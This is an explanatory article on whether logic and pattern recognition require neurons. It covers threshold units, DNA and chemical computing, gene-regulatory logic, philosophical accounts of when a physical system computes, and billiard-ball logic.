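# Does computation require neurons? Logic and pattern recognition in chemical, DNA, gene-regulatory and tissue systems

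## What neurons do, and three things "neural" can mean

In computation without neurons, physical systems that contain no nerve cells carry out logical operations or sort patterns. Candidates include mixtures of reacting chemicals, strands of DNA, genes that switch one another on and off, and living tissue outside the nervous system. In *Pattern recognition in the nucleation kinetics of non-equilibrium self-assembly*, for example, Evans, O’Brien and colleagues (2024) used DNA in a test tube to sort images. They designed 917 kinds of short DNA strand, called tiles, that can stick together into any of three flat shapes, each standing for one class of images. They took 18 small grayscale images, matched each of the 900 pixels to one kind of tile, and put more of a tile into the tube the lighter its pixel was. Scientific American's *A ‘Computer’ Built from DNA Can Find Patterns in Photographs*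 explains this code in plain terms. They then cooled the tube slowly for 150 hours, and for all 18 images the correct shape was the most common of the three.

This tube contains no nerve cells. Constantine Evans, the lead author, said in the University of Chicago's *physical processes can have hidden neural network-like abilities* that the aim was to find out whether the physics of a molecular system can tell combinations of chemicals apart "despite not having a brain of any kind". The general question is whether logic and pattern recognition need neurons, or at least something like them. Biologists care because cells and embryos respond selectively to their surroundings without a brain. Philosophers care because many of them think minds depend on some kind of computation. The answer depends on what a neuron does, and on how much of that a system must share to be called "neural".

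### How a neuron combines its inputs

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, combines them, and sends out its own signal when the combination is strong enough. *Neuronal Dynamics*, a textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, divides a typical neuron into three working parts. The dendrites, a set of branching fibres, collect the incoming signals. The soma, or cell body, adds them up, and the axon, a long thin fibre, carries the result to other neurons. An axon meets the next cell at a synapse. At most synapses in the vertebrate brain, a tiny gap separates the two cells, and a signal that reaches it triggers the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter. The neurotransmitter opens channels in the receiving cell, and charged atoms flow through them and change that cell's voltage.

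At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 65 millivolts below the outside. One signal at an excitatory synapse raises the voltage by roughly 1 millivolt, and a signal at an inhibitory synapse lowers it. When there are only a few signals, their effects roughly add. If the voltage rises 20 to 30 millivolts above rest, the cell fires a spike, a pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds and travels down the axon without changing shape. According to Gerstner and colleagues, firing usually takes 20 to 50 incoming spikes within a short time. All the spikes of a given neuron look alike, so only their number and timing carry information.

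The short time matters because the cell membrane leaks. According to the *Integrate-And-Fire Models* section of Neuronal Dynamics, a raised voltage decays towards rest with a time constant of about 10 milliseconds, so a 1-millivolt bump shrinks to about 0.37 millivolts after 10 milliseconds and 0.14 after 20. If a neuron fires at 25 millivolts above rest, 25 signals of 1 millivolt each will just about fire it when they arrive together. If the same signals are spread evenly over one second, they arrive 40 milliseconds apart. Each bump has almost disappeared before the next arrives, so the voltage never rises much more than 1 millivolt above rest.

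Inputs also differ in influence, so each in effect has its own weight. A neuron may have a thousand or more synapses but only one axon, and most neurons add up their inputs at the base of that axon. As Macmillan's *The postsynaptic neuron sums excitatory and inhibitory input* explains, a voltage change weakens as it spreads, so a synapse at the far tip of a dendrite has less influence.

### The threshold unit

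In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts left out most of this detail. They assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, that a fixed number of its synapses must be active at about the same time to fire it, and that a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. They also assumed that the only significant delay is at the synapse and that the wiring never changes. Under these assumptions, the sentence "this neuron fires at time t" is either true or false, and its truth depends only on which of the neuron's inputs fired one synaptic delay earlier.

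The modern descendant of their model is the threshold unit. It has inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, each of them 0 or 1, a weight w for each input, and a threshold θ:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and otherwise output = 0.

The 1943 version differs in small ways. McCulloch and Pitts counted synapses instead of using weights, and their sum had to exceed the threshold, while the modern one only has to reach it. In their model, a single active inhibitory synapse stops the neuron from firing, whereas a negative weight only subtracts from the sum. They proved that for any net with one kind of inhibition, there is a net with the other kind that gives the same results, though perhaps not at the same moment.

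A threshold unit can act as a logic gate, a device whose on/off output depends only on its on/off inputs, according to a fixed table. Logicians call the table a truth table, and it has one row for every possible combination of inputs. As Manicka and Levin (2019), in *Modeling somatic computation with non-neural bioelectric networks*, state the two most familiar rules, an AND gate gives a high output only if both inputs are high, and an OR gate does so if at least one is. Give both inputs a weight of 1. With a threshold of 2 the unit computes AND, and with a threshold of 1 it computes OR:

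| x₁ | x₂ | Weighted sum | AND (θ = 2) | OR (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Changing the wiring while leaving the threshold alone can also change what a cell computes, and this is closer to the 1943 picture. If a cell needs two active synapses to fire, it computes AND when each of its two inputs makes one synapse on it, and OR when each makes two. Halassa's *Is the Brain a Computer?* describes real neurons that respond only when two signals coincide, which amounts to AND, and others that either of two signals can drive alone, which amounts to OR.

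Some truth tables also require negative weights. With weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1, the unit gives 1 only when the first input is on and the second is off. From this unit, AND, OR and a simple delay, McCulloch and Pitts showed how to build a net for every truth table that gives 0 when all the inputs are 0. The restriction exists because their neurons cannot fire unless something excites them. The modern formula removes it, since a unit with one input of weight −1 and a threshold of 0 computes NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. McCulloch and Pitts also said that a net with a tape to read and write on can compute exactly the same numbers as a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer.

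McCulloch and Pitts's theorems show that threshold units are sufficient for logic, but not that they are necessary. They noted that indefinitely many different nets realise any one of their logical expressions. Two systems with the same truth table can therefore have very different internal structures. They also replaced nets that learn with fictitious nets that do not, gave the same logical treatment to both, and warned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

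### Patterns and attractors

Pattern recognition means sorting inputs with many parts into classes. The parts may be the pixels of an image. A smell is also a pattern, made up of many kinds of molecule in certain proportions. A logic gate with two inputs does a similar task, and the main difference is size. A truth table for n inputs has 2ⁿ rows, so one for an image of 100 black-or-white pixels would have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows, too many to write down. A recogniser therefore needs a much shorter rule that also gives sensible answers for inputs no one has tried.

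One such rule uses weights. Suppose the target pattern in a row of four pixels is bright, bright, dark, dark, or 1100. The first two pixels get a weight of 1 and the last two a weight of −1. The target then scores 2, its mirror image 0011 scores −2, and four bright pixels score 0. With a threshold of 2, the unit responds only to the target. With a threshold of 1, it also responds to the four patterns that differ from the target in a single pixel, such as 1000 or 1110, and rejects the other eleven of the sixteen possible inputs. Four weights and a threshold replace a sixteen-row table, and lowering the threshold lets the unit recognize some damaged versions of the target.

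Some systems instead sort inputs by settling into an attractor, a state or repeating cycle of states that the system moves towards from many starting points. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and if two bowls sit side by side, the marble's resting place shows which one it started in. All the starting points that lead to one attractor make up its basin. The physicist John Hopfield used this idea in a model of memory, a network in which learning shapes the dynamics so that each stored pattern has its own basin. A damaged copy that starts inside the basin drifts back to the original. Brains seem to use attractors as well. Halassa describes a ring of neurons in the fly in which a single bump of activity marks the direction the fly is facing and persists in the dark. Non-neural cells can also have attractors, because attractors depend on dynamics rather than cell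 type. Manicka and Levin simulated a patch of non-neural cells that acts as an AND gate, in which the output cell's voltage settles at one of two attractors, one strongly negative and one strongly positive.

The formula for the threshold unit does not involve cells either, so its inputs and weights can be any quantities that combine in the right way. In a test tube, the obvious choice is amounts of molecules. A DNA strand is a chain of four kinds of unit, A, T, C and G. A pairs only with T and C only with G, so two strands bind firmly where their sequences are complementary, meaning that each unit faces its partner. The concentration of a strand can then serve as a signal, with a high concentration standing for 1, a very low one for 0, and intermediate ones, if used, for values in between. Concentrations can also store memories. Caltech's *DNA-Based Neural Network Learns from Examples to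 Solve Problems* reports that a DNA network built by Kevin Cherry and Lulu Qian in 2025 stores what it has learned in the amounts of particular strands.

### Three readings of "neural"

In its strictest sense, "neural" means made of nerve cells. In a looser sense, a system is neural if it consists of neuron-like units, which are physical parts of any material that behave approximately as threshold units. In the loosest sense, a system is neural if its overall behaviour resembles that of a neural network, whatever its parts. The usual signs of resemblance are neural-like features such as weighted inputs, thresholds, adjustable connections, layers, and the recall of stored patterns by the network as a whole. People often slip between these senses, but for any two of them there are systems that are neural in one sense and not the other.

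Not all neurons behave like threshold units. According to Gerstner and colleagues, a few rare types of neuron in the mammalian retina never spike, which breaks McCulloch and Pitts's assumption that a neuron's activity is all or nothing. Neurons that carry signals over short distances can also release neurotransmitter without a spike. They still have a kind of threshold, because the voltage change must be large enough to open the channels that trigger release, as UEN Pressbooks' *Graded Potentials and Summation* explains. Halassa reports that some human neurons have dendrites that generate their own spikes, which is thought to let a single cell compute XOR. XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and no single threshold unit can compute it.

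The clearest case of neuron-like units without nerve cells is a DNA network that Cherry and Qian built in 2018. According to Caltech's *Test Tube Artificial Neural Network Recognizes Molecular Handwriting*, they encoded each handwritten digit as 20 strands chosen from a set of 100, in which each strand stood for one pixel of a 10-by-10 grid. The network correctly classified all 36 of the 6s and 7s that Cherry tried. Its units are only approximate neurons, because the output signals compete until one survives, whereas a textbook threshold unit compares its summed input with a fixed number. Still, a fair description of the result would mention that Cherry and Qian set out to build a small neural network from molecules.

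The image-sorting tiles are neural only in the loosest sense. Evans and colleagues list what they consider the hallmarks of neural computation, including the recognition of patterns with very many parts, reliance on many weak influences acting together, and robustness to noise, and they find much of this in their mixture. They also connect the way it selects a shape to Hopfield's model of memory. But they state that individual molecules do not explicitly mimic individual neurons, and no strand in the tube adds up weighted pixels, so the resemblance is only at the level of the whole mixture.

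### Three questions

This raises three separate questions. One is whether computation can happen without nerve cells. Electronic computers show that it can, so the more interesting questions are which other materials compute and whether any do so without an engineer. Manicka and Levin's tissue exists only in a computer simulation, which can show that a mechanism is possible. The DNA systems are real, but people designed their sequences, and for the image-sorting tiles a computer also chose which pixel went with which tile. Showing that evolution has produced computation without neurons would take evidence from natural organisms, which neither kind of work provides.

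Another question is whether computation can happen without neuron-like units. This is a better test than the first question, since a skeptic can always say that a DNA neural network computes because someone copied a brain. Answering yes requires a system that does logic or sorts patterns without any part that adds weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold.

The hardest question is whether there can be computation without any neural-like feature, partly because the answer depends on what counts as one. Thresholds are common in physics and chemistry. For example, a tile in Evans and colleagues' mixture tends to stay attached if it forms two bonds and to fall off if it forms only one, which is the same arithmetic as the AND column in the table above. If a bare threshold counts as a neural-like feature, very little that computes will lack one, and the claim that computation needs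 such features becomes close to trivial. If the feature must be something richer, such as adjustable weights or the recall of stored patterns, there are obvious candidates for a counterexample, including earlier DNA tiles that ran ordinary digital logic.

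## When a physical system counts as computing

Saying that DNA tiles ran digital logic, or that a cell does, connects a mathematical object to a physical system. Mathematicians can prove theorems about a truth table without considering what it might be built from. Its 0s and 1s are not among the physical properties of a tube of DNA, such as temperature and concentration. Philosophers therefore distinguish abstract computation, which is the mathematics, from physical or concrete computation, which happens in an actual object. The mathematical theory of computation does not cover the relation between the two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*.

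A decoding map links a system's physical states to the logical values they stand for. The designers of an ordinary computer chose high voltage to stand for 1 and low voltage for 0. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) follows a small sum, 01 + 10 = 11, through such a machine. A user encodes the problem by setting the voltages in two parts of the circuit to stand for 01 and 10. The circuit then runs, and the user decodes the final voltages as 11. Nobody has to do the sum on paper, but the user can trust the machine if doing so would give the same result, or one close enough for the purpose.

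The decoding map also separates computing from being simulated on a computer. Hydrologists can write programs that simulate a river, but this does not mean the river computes. The river would compute only if its water represented something, as the computer's voltages represent water in the simulation.

### Wolpert and Korbel's definition

Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, turned the decoding map into a general definition. (The journal version came out in January 2026, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *What does it mean to compute?* (2026); Wolpert is a professor there.) They describe a physical system by a set X of states, a set T of times and a rule f. If the system is in state x at time t, then f(t, t′, x) is its state at the later time t′. They describe the abstract machine in the same way, with its own set of states Y and its own rule g.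 An encoding φ assigns to each machine state y a set φ(y) of physical states, and the sets for different machine states do not overlap. The system emulates the machine if, for every y and every pair of times,

f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y)).

The left side is the set of physical states that the system reaches by time t′ from the states that encode y. The right side is the set of states that encode the machine's next state. The symbol ⊆ means that every state on the left is also in the set on the right, so a system that starts in a state encoding y ends in one encoding the machine's next state. The decoding map, φ⁻¹, takes a physical state back to the machine state it encodes.

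Suppose a machine consists of one bit that flips every second, and a circuit encodes 0 as 1–3 volts and 1 as 4–6 volts. The circuit emulates the machine if every voltage between 1 and 3 becomes one between 4 and 6 a second later, and every voltage between 4 and 6 becomes one between 1 and 3. It may turn 1.3 volts into 4.4 and 2.3 volts into 5.1, since both results encode 1. If it turns 2.9 volts into 3.5, it fails, because 3.5 encodes neither 0 nor 1. Encoding each value as a set of physical states leaves room for noise and lets two circuits run the same program without ever being in exactly the same physical state.

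Wolpert and Korbel allow the machine to be any that computer scientists study, including ones far weaker than a Turing machine, so an AND gate is enough. Their definition doesn't mention wires or cells, and they apply it to colliding billiard balls and reacting chemicals. But it excludes some systems that other people call computers. For example, mathematicians have constructed idealised fluid flows in which the path through a certain point enters a certain region if and only if a given Turing machine eventually halts. Wolpert and Korbel point out that such a flow shows whether the machine halts but not what it outputs, and that no states of the fluid correspond to the machine's intermediate steps.

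Wolpert and Korbel also distinguish constructed from non-constructed computers. An engineer who builds a constructed computer chooses the decoding map first and makes the device fit it. For a non-constructed computer, such as a cell, an insect colony or a brain, the scientist studying it has to infer a map or impose one. They concede that the boundary is blurred, since someone might alter a natural turbulent flow to make it carry out a different computation. Still, Cherry and Qian's DNA networks are clearly constructed, while the gene networks of a wild bacterium are clearly non-constructed. Brains are also non-constructed, so the lack of a map chosen in advance is not a weakness specific to systems without neurons.

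Leaving out the map from physical states to computational states matters because several maps usually fit the same system. A universal Turing machine takes a program and its data as input. An observer who considers only the runs of one program will see a machine that does nothing else. Wolpert and Korbel use this to prove that any physical system able to run every program also counts as running each one, depending on the map. They therefore ask for the whole set of machines that a system emulates, and leave open how to pick one as "the" computation.

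### One device, two gates

Very simple devices have the same problem. Fresco (2021), in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation*, describes an electrical gate that works with two ranges of voltage, 1–3 volts (low) and 4–6 volts (high). Its output is high only when both inputs are high. Here is the same device under the two possible labellings:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | High = 1, low = 0 (AND) | High = 0, low = 1 (OR) |
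|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The device is the same in the last two columns. The same reversal turns NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) into NOR (1 only if both are 0), and XOR into its opposite, XNOR.

Relabelling cannot turn this device into an XOR gate, however, or make an XOR device into something that a single threshold unit can compute. In the physical part of the table, one row out of four has a different output from the rest. Reversing the labels, even separately for each wire, can change which row that is and whether its output reads 1 or 0, but exactly one row will always differ from the other three. XOR gives 1 in two rows and 0 in the other two. This device does logic of the AND-or-OR kind under any labelling, and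 only the choice between AND and OR depends on the labels.

Devices with more than two levels allow more freedom in assigning 0 and 1. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, imagines one that emits more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. If 1 means "above 5 volts", the device is an AND gate. If 1 means "above 2.5 volts", it is an OR gate. A slightly different device emits more than 5 volts when exactly one input is above 5, less than 2.5 when both are below 2.5, and a middle voltage otherwise. It is an XOR gate with the threshold at 5 and an OR gate with the threshold at 2.5. So moving the threshold can change which gate a device is, even when high voltage always counts as 1.

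Natural systems don't come with labels saying which states mean 0 and which mean 1. Suppose a gene switches on only when two proteins are both abundant. It is an AND gate if abundance means 1, and an OR gate if scarcity means 1. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, determines which gate it is. Fresco reviews a proposal by Dewhurst to go by physical properties alone. This removes the ambiguity, but it implies that two gates in the same phone with slightly different voltages perform different computations. Coelho Mollo proposes that all the voltages a device responds to in the same way count as one digit. An electrical gate and a gate that works on flowing water can then compute the same thing, and the names AND and OR are assigned only at a later stage of description. Shagrir thinks the answer depends on what the states represent, and Fresco thinks it may depend on what the inputs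 and outputs are connected to in the environment.

Coelho Mollo's level is enough to decide whether a system does logic at all. Deciding where to draw the line between on and off is a more serious problem, but biologists can often settle it by experiment. If the next molecule in the chain responds only above a certain concentration, that concentration is the threshold between off and on.

### The argument that everything computes everything

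The freedom to choose a map led the philosopher Hilary Putnam to a drastic conclusion in 1988. His target was the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. He worked with finite-state automata, machines with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which, and at first he considered only automata without inputs. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the reasoning in detail, and it comes to this:

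1. A physical system runs an automaton for a period if some map from physical states to automaton states makes the two sequences match.
2. Any collection of physical states, however miscellaneous, may count as a single state for the purposes of the map.
3. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because it is always exposed to changing radiation and gravity from its surroundings.
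4. Every ordinary object therefore passes through a series of distinct states, which someone can group to match any automaton's sequence.
5. So every ordinary object runs every finite-state automaton without inputs.

In Putnam's example, a rock goes through seven different states between 12:00 and 12:07, one per minute. If we call the odd-numbered states A and the even-numbered ones B, the rock has run the automaton whose sequence is ABABABA. If running the right automaton were enough for having a mind, the rock would have one. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. He argued that whether something computes depends on how an observer interprets it. By this standard, the DNA in a test tube would compute, but so would the water. Saying that a non-neural system computes would therefore not distinguish it from other matter.

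Putnam conceded that automata with inputs and outputs are a harder case for his argument, because a rock does not have the right inputs and outputs. He argued instead that any system with the right input–output behaviour runs every automaton that has that behaviour. Chalmers illustrates how odd this is by comparing a program that always outputs 0 with one that checks whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. On Putnam's view, any system that runs one also runs the other.

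### What the rock lacks

Chalmers disputes the first premise. He thinks a system runs an automaton that goes from A to B only if any state standing for A would lead to a state standing for B, however the system got there. The rock fails because slightly different surroundings would have put it in a different state, and because the map leaves out any states of the automaton that did not come up in those seven minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a simpler example, a rock that warms by one degree at a time in the morning sun. If its successive temperatures are labeled 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock can be described as a NOT gate that keeps feeding its output back to itself. But in the evening, a rock at the first of these temperatures would cool instead of warming to the second.

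Chalmers himself shows that the reply is less decisive than it looks. An object satisfies all the conditionals for every automaton without inputs if it contains a clock (a part that reliably runs through a series of states) and a dial (a part that stays in whatever position someone sets it to). Chalmers concludes that these automata are too simple to matter, since they can only follow a fixed sequence of states. Even with inputs, an object that behaves correctly and records everything it has received satisfies the conditionals for every automaton with that behaviour. He therefore turns to automata whose states have many components. A physical system runs one of these only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system, and each region changes according to the automaton's rules, depending on the other regions. Very few objects do this for a complicated automaton.

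Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, falls back on a weaker claim, that over a finite time every open system goes through the same states as an automaton running a given program. This may be enough for his argument about minds, since it is not obvious why things that never happen should matter to experience. It is not enough for logic, because a device that matches one row of a truth table on one occasion may not match the others, and a logic gate must match them all.

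Gualtiero Piccinini offers a different remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the mechanistic account. On this view a computing system is a mechanism with organised parts, and its function is to process something according to a rule. The rule must depend only on differences that many materials could provide, such as high versus low. A hurricane does not compute because its parts have no functions. The account also allows for mistakes, since a calculator that gives the wrong sum has failed to do its job, whereas on Chalmers's view it has correctly computed some other function. The drawback is that the account needs an explanation of where functions come from. A DNA circuit gets its function from its designer's purpose, and a gene network presumably gets its function from natural selection, so evidence about the network's evolutionary history is relevant to whether it computes.

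Piccinini, with Neal Anderson, has more recently added a condition on the map between physical and logical states: a physical state should carry no more information about the course of the computation than the logical state it stands for. The warming rock breaks this condition because its exact temperature shows whether the sequence has reached its first 0 or its second, which can't be determined from the logical state 0 alone.

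Horsman and colleagues define physical computing as using a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract process. This requires a user that encodes the problem and decodes the result. The user need not be human or conscious, but it must exist, and whether it does is a question of fact. They compare a circuit whose output nothing decodes to Egyptian hieroglyphs in the centuries when nobody could read them, which could have communicated something but did not. Fitting a description to a system afterwards does not count as computing either, because the system is no longer being used to predict anything.

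How strict this requirement is depends on what can be a user. In *When does a control system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) apply the framework to the centrifugal governor, a pair of spinning balls that works a valve to regulate the steam in an engine. Opponents of the idea that thinking is computation have long used the governor as an example of clever behaviour without computing. Horsman and colleagues conclude that it does compute, with the engine as its user. If an engine can be a user, the rest of a cell presumably can be too, and the requirement then excludes much less than it first seemed to.

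Wolpert and Korbel limit the map instead. Without a limit, the encoded starting state could, in the extreme case, already contain the answer, and the physical system would only have to preserve it. To prevent this, they suggest that encoding and decoding should be easy to compute, for example in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This limit works for large problems but is far too loose for small ones, because an encoder that could compute the AND of two bits by itself would easily meet it. The same concern applies to trained readouts, in which a computer fits a weighted sum to a system's measured responses.

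### Tests for a claimed computation

These replies disagree about what computing is, but they suggest three experimental checks. First, the decoding map must be fixed in advance, because anyone can find a map that fits the results afterward. Second, the system must give correct answers on inputs that weren't used to choose the map. No experiment can observe what a system would have done with a different input, but testing new inputs is the usual way to get evidence about it. Third, the answer must not be hidden in the encoding or the readout. One way to check this is to skip the physical process and apply an equally simple readout directly to the encoded input. If that still gives the right answer, the process contributed nothing to the computation.

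Even a gate with only four possible input combinations can be tested on new inputs. Suppose biologists suspect that a gene acts as a gate, and they use its output with both signals absent and with both present to define off and on. AND and OR give the same outputs in those two cases. The two cases with only one signal present can then test the biologists' prediction, and they also distinguish AND from OR.

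### A falling stone and a logic chip

Someone could drop a stone, measure the height and time of its fall, notice that a formula containing the strength of gravity connects them, and claim that the stone has calculated that strength. Horsman and colleagues use a similar claim as an example of bad reasoning. The observer chose the computation after seeing the result, so the claim fails the requirement that the map be fixed in advance.

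A stone can also fail to count as computing for a subtler reason. Suppose someone raises it one metre for each of two bits that is 1, drops it, and reads a fall of more than 0.55 seconds as 1. A one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds and a two-metre fall about 0.64, so the result is 1 only when both bits are 1. The map is fixed in advance and the answers are right, but the fall itself does no logic. The person adds the bits by lifting the stone and applies the threshold by reading the clock. Measuring the height with a ruler before the drop would work just as well.

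Yet a falling stone can compute square roots in a way that passes every check. Apart from air resistance, a stone dropped from 4.905n metres takes √n seconds to land. After checking this rule at n = 1 and n = 4, one can drop the stone from 9.81 metres, where n = 2, and time the fall to get the square root of 2, about 1.41. The fall itself does the computing, whereas a ruler would give the root only if someone had already worked out where to put unevenly spaced marks.

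A stone that falls off a cliff with nobody there also passes the checks, since it obeys the same rule. Piccinini would say that it does not compute because computing is not its function, and Horsman and colleagues would say so because nothing uses the result. Chalmers accepts that every physical system performs some computation. This barely weakens claims about logic and pattern recognition, which are much more specific than a square-root law. It does mean, though, that passing the checks shows only what a system can compute. Whether a natural system computes for a purpose depends on whether the organism uses the output.

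An ordinary logic chip easily counts as computing. Its makers fix the voltages for 0 and 1 before anyone uses it, each input bit has its own wire, and the result is read only from the output wires. A chip that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years, so almost every sum it does is new. Engineers trust it because they have tested each kind of gate and the rules for connecting them. Swapping the labels for 0 and 1 gives another definite function. If high voltage is read as 0 instead of 1, the adder computes a + b + 1, ignoring overflow.

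A chip can also be wrong. Intel's Pentium processor had a famous fault in its floating-point unit, which handles numbers with fractions. This was a fault because the makers had said what the unit was supposed to compute. If air slows a falling stone and the square root comes out too large, the mistake is in the formula someone chose for the stone, not in how it fell.

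## Logic without neuron-like parts

An adder chip contains several kinds of gate, but NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1, would be enough. Copies of it, wired together, produce the other familiar gates:

- x NAND x is NOT x, because two 1s give 0 and two 0s give 1.
- NOT (x NAND y) is x AND y, because NAND is AND with its output reversed.
- (NOT x) NAND (NOT y) is x OR y. It gives 0 only when both NOTs give 1, which happens only when x and y are both 0.

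XOR takes four NANDs. One computes m = x NAND y, two more combine m with each input, and the last combines their results:

| x | y | m = x NAND y | x NAND m | y NAND m | Last NAND (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any other truth table can be built from AND, OR and NOT. Each row that should give 1 becomes an expression that joins all the inputs with ANDs, with a NOT in front of every input that is 0 in that row. This expression gives 1 only for that row. Joining the expressions for all such rows with ORs gives the full table. For example, a three-input table that gives 1 only for 101 and 110 becomes (x AND NOT y AND z) OR (x AND y AND NOT z). A table with no 1s can be written as x AND NOT x. Since NAND gates can be combined to make AND, OR and NOT, a material that supplies NAND gates and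 a way to connect them can carry out every truth table.

### What one threshold unit cannot do

A threshold unit can compute NAND. With two weights of −1 and a threshold of −1, the four possible sums are 0, −1, −1 and −2, and only the last falls short. But no choice of weights and threshold gives XOR. If one did, the four rows of the table would require:

- 0 < θ (inputs 0, 0 give 0)
- w₁ ≥ θ (inputs 1, 0 give 1)
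- w₂ ≥ θ (inputs 0, 1 give 1)
- w₁ + w₂ < θ (inputs 1, 1 give 0)

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ > θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last line.

Three threshold units in two layers can compute XOR, because XOR is (x OR y) AND (x NAND y). But logic doesn't require threshold units, since any logic function can be built from parts that compute NAND, whether or not those parts add up their inputs. A part that computes NAND may or may not be neuron-like, but a single part that computes XOR in one step is not a threshold unit, whatever it is made of.

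### Connecting gates

Most useful circuits feed the output of one gate into others, which requires more of a material than a single gate does. First, the response must be nonlinear. If the output were ax + by + c, the outputs for 00 and 11 would have the same sum as the outputs for 01 and 10, a + b + 2c. For AND, the first pair sums to 1 and the second to 0, so no linear response can produce it. The two sums also differ for OR, NAND and XOR, which rules those out too.

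The material must also restore weak signals. If each gate passed on only 90 per cent of its signal, a 1 would shrink to about 0.48 after seven gates and be hard to tell from a 0. A good gate restores a slightly weak 1 to full strength and brings a slightly raised 0 back down to 0.

One output must be able to drive several inputs, as m does in the XOR circuit. A circuit diagram shows this as a branching wire, but Fredkin and Toffoli point out in *Conservative Logic* that copying a physical signal normally takes a source of energy and a device such as an amplifier. Finally, signals must not flow backwards. If a later gate disturbs the one that feeds it, the earlier gate no longer computes what it did when tested alone.

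### Memory that can grow

A system that can implement every truth table cannot necessarily run every program. In *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation*, Akhlaghpour (2020) calls it a common misconception that a NAND gate is enough for Turing-completeness, the ability to compute whatever a Turing machine can. A circuit of gates without memory accepts a fixed number of inputs, so it can compute only what a look-up table can.

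Adding a fixed amount of memory helps with some problems, such as finding the remainder when a number of any length is divided by 7. A machine can read the digits from left to right and keep only the remainder so far, multiplying it by 10, adding the next digit and reducing the result again. For 365, the remainders are 3, 1 and 1. Seven memory states are enough, however long the number is. But no fixed number of states is enough to check whether a string of brackets of any length is balanced, because the machine has to count the open brackets, and there may be more of them than it has states. A Turing machine can do this because its tape has no set length. Real machines don't have infinite tapes, but Akhlaghpour's account requires only that the machine's design not fix the amount of memory, so that it can take on more during a run.

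Akhlaghpour argues that the usual models of biological computation fail this test. Neural networks, signalling pathways and gene networks all have a fixed number of changing quantities. Mathematicians have shown that some such systems can imitate a Turing machine by storing the whole tape in the digits of a single quantity, but in practice a physical quantity holds a few dozen bits at most. The systems in these proofs are also structurally unstable, which means that an arbitrarily small change in their equations can produce different behaviour, even without noise. Cristopher Moore, who gave the first such proof, conjectured that no structurally stable system with a fixed number of quantities is Turing-complete. The conjecture, still open in 2020, applies equally to fixed networks of neurons and to chemical systems.

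RNA, a chain molecule closely related to DNA, could supply the missing memory because enzymes can make it longer. Akhlaghpour designed sets of editing rules that would compute anything computable. In the most plausible version, the enzymes only cut and rejoin RNA at fixed distances from certain marker sequences, and the RNA matches up brackets by folding. Nobody has found such a system in a cell. Akhlaghpour thinks one may exist unnoticed, partly because universal computation is easy to achieve once memory can expand, but that ease is only weak evidence that evolution has built such a system.

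### Billiard balls

In 1982, Fredkin and Toffoli described a computer made of colliding balls. Identical hard balls travel along the lines of a grid, one unit of distance per unit of time. A ball at a given place and time means 1, and no ball means 0. Where two paths cross, a ball that arrives alone goes straight on. If two arrive together, they bounce off each other at right angles and leave by two other exits.

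Each of the two collision exits carries a ball only when both p and q are 1, which is AND. Each straight exit carries a ball only when its own input is 1 and the other is 0. To get NOT, the operator always sends a ball down P, so the straight exit from P has a ball exactly when q is 0. Both collision exits then carry the value of q, so the gate also copies q. AND and NOT together give NAND. Fixed mirrors connect the gates by turning a ball, delaying it, or letting two paths cross without interfering.

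These collisions are reversible, but AND is not. Three different pairs of inputs give 0 under AND, so the pair can't be recovered from the 0 alone. The balls preserve this information by leaving through the other exits, and in a large circuit these unwanted balls pile up. Fredkin and Toffoli proposed copying out the answer and then sending everything else through a mirror image of the circuit, which undoes the computation and returns the remaining balls to where they started. In principle, the computer does not have to dissipate any energy internally.

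In Fredkin and Toffoli's theoretical billiard-ball model, no ball adds up its inputs or compares a sum with a threshold, so the model is the clearest counterexample to the idea that logic needs neuron-like units. It is also the least realistic, because it assumes perfectly hard balls, instant collisions without friction, and exact starting positions. The model also has no way of restoring signals. If each collision only doubled an error in a ball's position, an error of a millionth of a grid unit would exceed a whole unit after 20 collisions.

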